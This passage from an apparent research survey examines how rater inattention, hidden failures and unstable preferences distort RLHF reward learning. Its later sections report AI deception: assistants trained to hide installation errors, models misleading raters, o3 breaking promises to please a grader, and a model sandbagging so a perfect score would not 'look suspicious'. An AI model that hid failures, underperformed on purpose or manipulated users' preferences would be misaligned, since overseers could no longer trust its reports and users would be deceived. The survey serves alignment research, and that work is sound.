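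The formula comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. In the theory's standard version, β is 1 divided by the effort required per unit of information. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, so Xing uses it as an assumption motivated by the theory.

Suppose raters compare two pairs of computer programs. In the first pair, the only difference is that one program has slightly tidier comments. In the second pair, one program has a security hole that takes careful reading to find.

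| Difference | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Raters who pick the better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier comments | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| No security hole | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |

Xing calls the choice about comments *hard because close* and the choice about security *hard because hidden*. A standard reward model is fitted only to the votes and assumes the same β for every pair, so it estimates both gaps at 0.2. A language model trained on it would get as much reward for tidying its comments as for closing the security hole. Xing thinks confusing the two is dangerous for alignment because subtle misbehaviour is likely to be hard to see.

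### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is small.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −⅔ε |
| A over C | 2 | ½ε | ε | 2⅔ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3⅓ε |

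Raters easily notice that B is better than C but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. To fit a Bradley–Terry model, fix C's score at 0 and write x for A's score and y for B's. When votes are nearly even, the best fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log odds. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the fit minimizes

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

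Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε

so x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best of the three and most raters said so.

The reversal also occurs at larger values of ε. At ε = 0.4, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. B's wins over C outweigh its losses to A, so B wins 64% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%.

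More labels in the same proportions would confirm this ranking, but different proportions could change it. For example, the fit would put A first if the dataset had more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. The learned reward therefore depends on which comparisons the developers happened to request as well as on what people value.

### The cycle test

The example fails because no set of scores can reproduce its log odds. If such scores existed, the log odds from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A would sum to zero. Here they sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The least-squares fit spreads this discrepancy evenly and lowers each log odds by 5/3 ε, which turns A's lead over B into a deficit.

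Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry reward can match the votes exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared items. Equal attention to every pair passes this test because it only rescales the rewards. A consistent preference for long answers also passes if length adds a fixed bonus to each answer's score. Failing the test shows that the reward model is missing something, but a wrong reward can still pass.

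A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem, because votes alone can't separate rewards, attention and defaults. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the votes perfectly. Even if we rule out defaults, the votes don't determine the sizes of the gaps between rewards. In the example, A's reward could be 10 instead of 2 if attention were ε/9 for A against B and ε/10 for A against C. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with planners and rewards, limited to a rater's choices between answers.

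### How many labels inattention costs

Even if the assistant knows β and there are no defaults, low attention makes labels expensive. Suppose one answer is better than the other by δ, and the task is to find out which. Xing proves that keeping the chance of error below α requires at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. With a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 81 labels at β = 0.2, 324 at β = 0.1 and 1,296 at β = 0.05. Each halving of attention quadruples the number. At β = 0, no number is enough.

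Rater inattention is a problem for methods that reduce the number of labels needed by selecting which pairs to compare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, another label reveals most about the reward gap when raters are evenly split, so these methods favour pairs predicted to split raters evenly. But if raters split evenly because nobody notices the difference, their labels are random and reveal nothing about the gap. A related theorem shows that methods that choose each question based on earlier answers are also limited by how much attention raters pay.

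### Votes on chatbots and choices between bars

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of model scores could account for 4.2% of the total squared log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

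The votes come close to fitting a single reward, but not exactly. Limited attention may explain the misfit, but Xing points out that pooling votes from many people and many kinds of request can also create cycles. Uniform slips would also make the votes fail the test. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C about 99% of the time. If raters slip on 10% of all votes, the observed rates become 82%, 82% and 89%, but the model would predict 95% for A over C from the two rates of 82%.

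The excess was largest for coding, where answers are hard to check, but it wasn't statistically significant there. There was no excess for mathematics. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result.

β is easier to estimate from a laboratory dataset, because the experimenters knew the true gaps. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The slope relating their log odds of choosing correctly to the true gap ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. By Xing's formula, learning about small gaps would take 36 times as many labels from the least sensitive person as from the most sensitive. The slope also reflects eyesight and effort, so it isn't a pure measure of attention.

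Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the size and direction of the gap in quality between the two bars, but almost none about its size alone. Response times carried 0.035 bits about its size, with the average falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. Each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step increase in its real quality. This may reflect a default, or people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

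### When the rater's state changes

A rater's attention and defaults may also change over a shift. A tired rater might check less, which would lower β, and a distressed one might start to favour comforting answers, which would change η. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on lasting strain, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm all day.

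They use made-up numbers to show why the effect of strain on raters might not average out, even in a large workforce. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer because of the strain. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer, however many raters there are, and the reward model scores comforting answers 0.12 points higher. Training can magnify this bias. If the penalty for drifting from the original language model has a strength of 0.1, the extra reward multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by about 3.3.

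Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for an audit, but they don't measure a real effect. Most of the existing evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they found little about people who rank answers. Their planned pilot would test whether they can reliably detect an unusually comforting style in three versions of one language model, but it couldn't show that raters' strain caused the style. A direct test would need records of each rater's choices over time and of what the rater had been reading, which only the companies involved have.

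### Giving suspect labels less weight

Developers can try to correct for bad labels after collecting them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the constant β of ordinary RLHF with a separate value for each comparison. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and the label then gets

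β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Three suspect labels then pull on the reward model far less than one sound label does.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The labels were simulated, with three choosing the biased answer for each one choosing the correct answer. These are the shares of correct answers on the larger of two datasets:

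| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training on the labels | 42.4% |
| Trained with a constant β | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a β for each comparison | 67.6% |

This method only reweights the raters' choices. The information it needs to favour a correct minority comes from the judge and from examples with known answers, which the researchers used to calibrate the judge and to set k and θ. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over training with a constant β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. If no rater had chosen the correct answer, there would have been no correct labels to favour. The method also would not expose a security flaw that both the raters and the judge missed.

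The method could also be called paternalistic, because a language model decides when people don't mean what they say. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is fair for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but weaker for matters of taste. A patient may choose a reassuring answer over a blunt one because its tone swayed her or because she wants reassurance. In the second case, a model that marks her choice as bias would discard a real preference. The model could instead flag the comparison and ask her to look again, which would leave the decision with her and produce new evidence.

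### What response times add

Response times add information that the labels lack. Psychologists often use the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence builds up at an average speed v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold b for one option or −b for the other. The log odds of choosing the first option are 2bv, so the choice probabilities have the same form as in Bradley–Terry, but the model also predicts that people decide faster when v is farther from zero.

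*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to measure how strongly different people care. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer X (v = 0.5), 30% strongly prefer Y (v = −2), and all have the same threshold (b = 1). X wins 52% of the votes, although the average preference favours Y. Choices alone can't reveal this, but the raters who strongly prefer Y answer in about half the time. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method finds the true average even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice, as long as all raters share the same threshold.

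Xing suggests that response times can also separate near-ties from large gaps that raters failed to see. The bar experiment doesn't test this, because both bars were in plain view. The drift-diffusion model also gives reason to doubt it. The times below are in arbitrary units.

| Rater | v | b | Picks the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a close pair | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
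| Careful, but the difference is hidden | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Hasty, with an obvious difference | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |

Response times reveal raters who answer hastily. But if a hard-to-notice difference between two options only slows the build-up of evidence, a careful rater who misses it can't be distinguished by response time from one who finds the options nearly equal.

Response times also depend on the rater's reading speed and the difficulty of the task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group of similar choices, such as those by one rater, and uses only their order. On synthetic data with simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as many comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model. The test on language data used agreement between raters, not response time, as the sign of a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues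 note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so the value of these times for judging long answers remains unproven.

### Better questions and aids to raters

Another way to get more information is to direct a rater's attention before she answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this with robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might keep it away from the laptop but forget about its distance from people. The robot detects which features her demonstrations neglected and discards what it had inferred about them. It then tells her to focus on those features and asks her to compare movements that differ in them.

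In simulations, choosing questions this way improved the robot's results by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, better questions and explanations each helped, and helped more together. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well people and robots would do with a faulty list.

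Narrowing attention loses information about trade-offs. If Ana considers only the distance to people, her answers don't show how much of it she would give up to keep the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot with explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the highlighted feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but haven't tested this with people.

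Aids can also point raters at the wrong things. When the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues scored documents against detailed checklists written by experts, they took more than twice as long as when they compared two documents directly, and their scores favoured the better one only 54% of the time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters checked translations in which an earlier rater had already marked errors. This improved the ratings, as measured by agreement between separate groups. When the researchers planted false error marks, raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in. An AI system that highlights possible flaws could therefore help raters notice more but also pass on its own mistakes, and it can't help with events that raters have no way to check.

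## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

A rater who misses a security hole in a program could have found it by reading the code more carefully. But suppose the assistant ran the program on a remote computer, the program crashed, and the record she receives doesn't mention the crash. More time and attention wouldn't help her, because she has no way to tell this run from one that didn't crash. Either someone has to change the information she receives, or the learner has to account for what was hidden from her when it interprets her feedback.

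In an early experiment with human feedback, which OpenAI described in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. As Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the raters sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was holding the ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball.

### A failure that leaves no trace

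Feedback rests on *partial observation* when different events can look the same to the rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs a graphics driver. Once the driver works, the assistant can stop, install CUDA (a software package that needs the driver) in the usual way, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only a log of messages. If the assistant suppresses the errors and the installation fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

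For the rater, the driver is worth 1 and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. The total is −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the driver, so she values this log at the average, −2. She values a log with an error message at −4.

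| After the driver, the assistant | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF treats the rater as if she saw everything, so it learns the values in the last column and trains the assistant to hide errors. She already suspects that some silent logs hide failures, but logging errors would look better to her only if she thought more than 83% of silent logs did. The assistant doesn't need to intend to deceive her, or even know that she exists, because training reinforces whatever produces the better-looking log.

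### Paying to look good

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its true reward more than the best policy for that reward would, so it looks better than that policy. They call a related failure *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up true reward to stop the rater from underestimating the reward it earns.

Their example is an assistant that installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for it. This time a failure produces an error message and an ordinary success produces no message. The assistant can prove its success with a detailed log, but the rater would rather not read one. Suppose Python is worth 1 and NumPy 5, a failure and a detailed log of a success are each worth −1, and the installation again works half the time. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, a trusting rater is 90% sure that the assistant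 installed it, and a suspicious rater is 10% sure.

| After Python, the assistant | True average reward | As it looks to a trusting rater | As it looks to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Installs NumPy with a detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trusting rater trains the assistant to stop early and take credit for NumPy, while the suspicious rater trains it to produce logs she doesn't want. Making raters more sceptical therefore replaces one failure with the other. No level of trust trains the assistant to install quietly, because to the rater a quiet installation looks the same as stopping when it works and worse when it fails.

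These two failures cover every case of this kind. For any policy,

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, if training picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, the rater's overestimate must be larger than for the best policy, her underestimate must be smaller, or both. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, since she could then work out its average reward without looking at any logs, but they consider this unrealistic.

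### When the true reward stays ambiguous

A learner that knows what the rater sees and believes can do better, because it can interpret her feedback as a judgment of what she thought had happened. But if two outcomes always look the same to her, her choices reveal only their average value. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, and her choices imply an average value of 11. Both outcomes may be worth 11 to her, or the ordinary success may be worth 1 and the one with suppressed errors 21. No number of comparisons can rule out the second possibility, and an assistant that adopted it would hide errors even though it correctly modeled what she sees and believes.

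The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity. The rater sees NumPy fail both with and without Python installed, which reveals the value of having Python. The learner can then infer the value of stopping after installing Python, so a silent log leaves only one unknown, the value of a success that produces no output.

In four simulated settings where they knew the rater's beliefs, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a learner that allowed for partial observation. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other learner found it in three settings. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

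### Modelling what the rater believes

The 2024 paper represents a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could hold in mind. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The rater's score for a program is the sum of each feature's value to her, weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The program's true value is the same sum calculated from the features it actually has. If the developer knows what she believed about each program, each score gives one equation for the unknown feature values.

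In their main example, the rater misses a flaw. Suppose that validity is worth 2 to her and a security flaw −5.

| Program | What it is | What she believes it is | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Valid but flawed | Valid | 2 | −3 |
| Second | Valid but flawed | Valid but flawed | −3 | −3 |

If she sees only programs like the first, her scores contain no information about how she values flaws. A learned reward that adds points for every flaw would fit them perfectly. If she also scores the second program, a learner with the information that she missed the first flaw and caught the second can infer that a flaw is worth −5. It can then correct her first score, although she never notices the mistake.

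The remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the feature values that would leave her scores the same but alter the true value of something the assistant could do. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if adding and subtracting her beliefs about the examples, in suitable proportions, can reproduce every combination of features that could really occur.

The method works both for flaws she overlooked and for flaws she couldn't see. But someone has to know which flaws she missed, and that is hardest when nobody else saw them either. Lang and Forré show that the developer's model doesn't have to match her beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every reward and set of scores that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. But a more general model may leave more ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, though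 the idea is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

### What raters think an agent can do

When a clip stops partway through a task, the rater also can't see what would have happened next. The regret model of Knox and colleagues assumes she judges the end of a clip by the best anyone could do from there. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that she judges it by what she thinks this particular agent would do.

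Suppose a rater compares two clips, one ending with a self-driving car on a cliff road and the other with it on a safe road. The safe road is worth 0. On the cliff road, the right decision later earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the rater expects the car to decide correctly 80% of the time, she values the cliff road at 6 and prefers it. If the car decides correctly only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −2, and training on her preference teaches the car to choose a road where it usually makes the wrong decision.

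To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analyzed 46 people per group, using only the answers that participants were extremely confident about.

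People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

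The study shows that people's beliefs about things outside a clip can change how they rate it. It doesn't show which ratings would have trained a better car, because no car learned from them. Dandekar and colleagues studied that question in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random and simulated raters assumed a certain rate of random moves.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Average return if raters assume no random moves | Average return if raters know the rate |
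|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| 50% | −8.5 | −7.4 |

Raters' accurate beliefs about the agent helped when it was clumsy, but at 10% the raters who overestimated it trained it better. The researchers recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

### Whether assistance games remove the reason to mislead

RLHF reinforces deceptive inflation because it rewards whatever earns good ratings. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and on what really happens, and the human's ratings matter only as evidence about θ. A failed installation is still worth −5 even if the human thinks it worked, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving her.

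*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best assistant turns on logging so that the human can see errors. The assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is initially off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, because its average value is −0.5. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when CUDA works, which gives an average value of 0.5.

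This protection depends on the assistant's model of the human. An assistant that wrongly assumes the human sees everything will take her approval of a log that shows no errors as evidence that she wants errors hidden. It would then hide them to serve her.

Even if it models the human correctly, an optimal assistant may sometimes have to *interfere with observations*. Emmons and colleagues define this as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. They find three reasons an optimal assistant might do this.

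**The assistant can't communicate what it sees.** A human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA. She can see which are available, but only the assistant can see which work with her other software. If it can't tell her, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from her list. As in the off-switch game with private information, this happens even though she plays optimally. A human who knows the assistant's rule also learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the human observes.

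**An assistant can learn a human's preferences by misleading her.** A human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and a little about its brand. Later, the assistant will have to choose for her between a computer with graphics processors and one without. Her choice between the real options reveals only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one of them look like it has graphics processors, her choice reveals which type she prefers.

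A Boltzmann-rational human can earn more on average when she has less information. Suppose she has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which she then values at its average of 4. If β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, as they are when the manual lists 0 and 1.

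| Reason to interfere | If both can tell each other everything | If the human plays optimally |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what the assistant knows | Disappears | Remains |
| To learn what the human wants | Disappears | Disappears |
| To make her choice easier | Remains | Disappears |

Optimal play removes the second reason only because she could use her choice of computer as a code for the preference the assistant needs to know. Emmons and colleagues think real people are unlikely to do this. They also expect interference to matter even when an assistant can send messages, because communication takes time and may be misunderstood.

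They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. This defence is weak in the example of the computer with imaginary graphics processors, because few users know their assistant's policy, and one who doesn't would believe something false.

A simple shopping game shows how much the assistant should hide. Each of five products has two qualities, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of two of them. The assistant can hide products before she chooses. These are the average values of her choice for two extreme kinds of human:

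| Products hidden | Human who chooses at random | Human who always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding one product helps both, but hiding four amounts to making the decision for her. In simulations, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant should hide more when it has more private information, and almost everything when the human chooses nearly at random. An assistant that underestimates her β could therefore take over choices she would have made well.

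### Language models and their graders

The work above is mostly mathematics and simulation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues (2024) was an early test with language models. According to Lang and Forré, the models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs. This supports the prediction that training can exploit rater error. But those people might have caught the mistakes with more time or skill, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody could see. The models are also several generations old.

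*RLHS* (2025) asks raters to judge advice after they have seen a simulation of what happens next, rather than as soon as they receive it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this made AI consultants much more useful than standard RLHF did, while users stayed highly satisfied. Some rater error therefore comes from judging too early. Hindsight can't correct a failure that never comes to light, however, and a simulation can be wrong. According to the paper, a simple simulation also may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

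A trained model might also learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI model that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. They call this *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The assistant that hid installation errors could do so without any such belief.

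To measure this, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task regardless of the consequences and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The contrast matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that the company wants the same thing.

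Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke it, for two stages of training of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | If the grader rewards finishing the task | If the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
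| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a different model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

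This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's verdict. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released product. The grader in the documents was an automated program, so the experiment didn't measure human error. It does give a reason to expect that some models will look for a rater's mistakes. Lang and colleagues' assistant repeats whatever looked good in training, whereas a reward-seeker could exploit a rater's blind spot as soon as it learned of one. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained access to answers it was not supposed to see. The model deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

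## Whether people have settled preferences to report

In every model so far, the human has had a definite preference, θ, for the assistant to infer, even if she chose carelessly, missed a flaw or trusted an incomplete log. The game is defined so that Ana observes θ before the first move and it never changes. Even with a perfect model of her errors, the assistant's inference could go wrong if she hasn't yet learned what she likes, has no view until someone asks, or changes her mind. It could also go wrong if the assistant serves several people who disagree.

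### People who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant can help someone who is still learning which options are good. Suppose Ana has moved to a town with four cafés. Each serves a good lunch on a certain share of days, but she doesn't know the shares. Every day she suggests a café, the assistant books that one or another, and she finds out whether the lunch is good. The assistant sees her suggestions but never learns how she liked the food. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

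If Ana already knew the best café and only misspoke now and then, the assistant could book whichever one she suggests most often, and its expected total regret would stay finite however many lunches it booked. If she is still learning which café is best, the same rule can fail permanently. For example, if her first lunch at the best café happens to be bad, she may go back to a mediocre one. The assistant then takes her repeated suggestions as a sign that she prefers it, and neither tries the best café again. A better assistant books every café occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most common suggestion. Its average regret per lunch shrinks to zero if she most often suggests the café with the best record so far.

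A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose Ana chooses between two cafés, one that serves good lunches 90% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. She suggests the same café after a good lunch and the other after a bad one. Alone, she would keep eating at the worse café on a fifth of days, because even the better one sometimes disappoints her. But an assistant can infer from each suggestion how the last lunch went, so it can choose as well as if it had observed the quality of each lunch directly. If she instead suggested the café with the higher running average, she would often suggest the same café after a single bad lunch, and the assistant wouldn't know that the lunch was bad.

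In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, an assistant helping this erratic learner had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The assistant raised the learner's total reward by 3.75, whereas one that assumed the learner already knew the best option lowered it by 1.97. The same assumption hurt four of the five kinds of learner tested, all of which were simple programs. The erratic strategy became less attractive when the human's choices took effect immediately, because the assistant could no longer override a bad one.

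Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an assistant could infer just by watching a learner. They first assume only that her average regret shrinks to zero. The assistant can then find her best option by assuming it is whatever she did last, and its total regret is at most 1 more than hers. But it can't work out how she ranks the rest. Someone who always orders coffee may like tea just as much or hate it, so the assistant wouldn't know whether to offer her tea if the coffee ran out.

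The second kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational, and her estimates approach the true rewards over time. As in the earlier coffee example, the assistant can infer how much she values each option from her continuing mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the assistant's average error shrinks to zero along with hers, once she has tried every option. But the assistant must know β, and the guarantee is weak for options she rarely picks. The assistant may also be able to predict her choice probabilities this well, but that is still a conjecture.

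### Answers with no preference behind them

In both models, there is a true θ for Ana to discover. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions even when they have no view on them. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF has the same problem, especially when raters judge matters of value. They sort answers into four categories. The scores below come from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and each row shows one rater's repeated scores for the same exchange.

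| Category | Where the answer comes from | Exchange | Scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
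| Measurement artefact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps still forming | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

Slips and fatigue belong mostly in the third category. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They put 25 in the first category, 14 in the second, four in the third and one in the last. These figures cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The sorting also relies on a judgement about whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent rating of generic content was classed as a non-attitude.

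A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When the same rater scored two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These inconsistencies don't fully average out, because the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

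Filtering could also introduce bias. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the difference, and some lenient raters may sincerely hold lenient views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They propose easier first steps: repeating a few items in a later session, rewording some, varying the order, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two raters consistently interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting.

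A defender of standard methods can reply that better models of noise would handle all this. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, but not when the answers merely follow the wording of the question. That distinction causes a problem for an assistance game because the assistant chooses how to word its questions, so if Ana forms a preference while answering, the assistant has helped decide what she wants.

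### Preferences that the assistant can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's preferences, θ, change from step to step, partly in response to the assistant's actions. In their main example, the assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100, and he returns to his original views if the assistant stops. If the assistant shows them for three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an assistant that maximizes this total will convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

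The designer could let a different version of Bob judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices, shown here for a Bob who starts with his original views.

| Whose values count | What the assistant does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him | It gains by making him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him | His earlier objections don't count |
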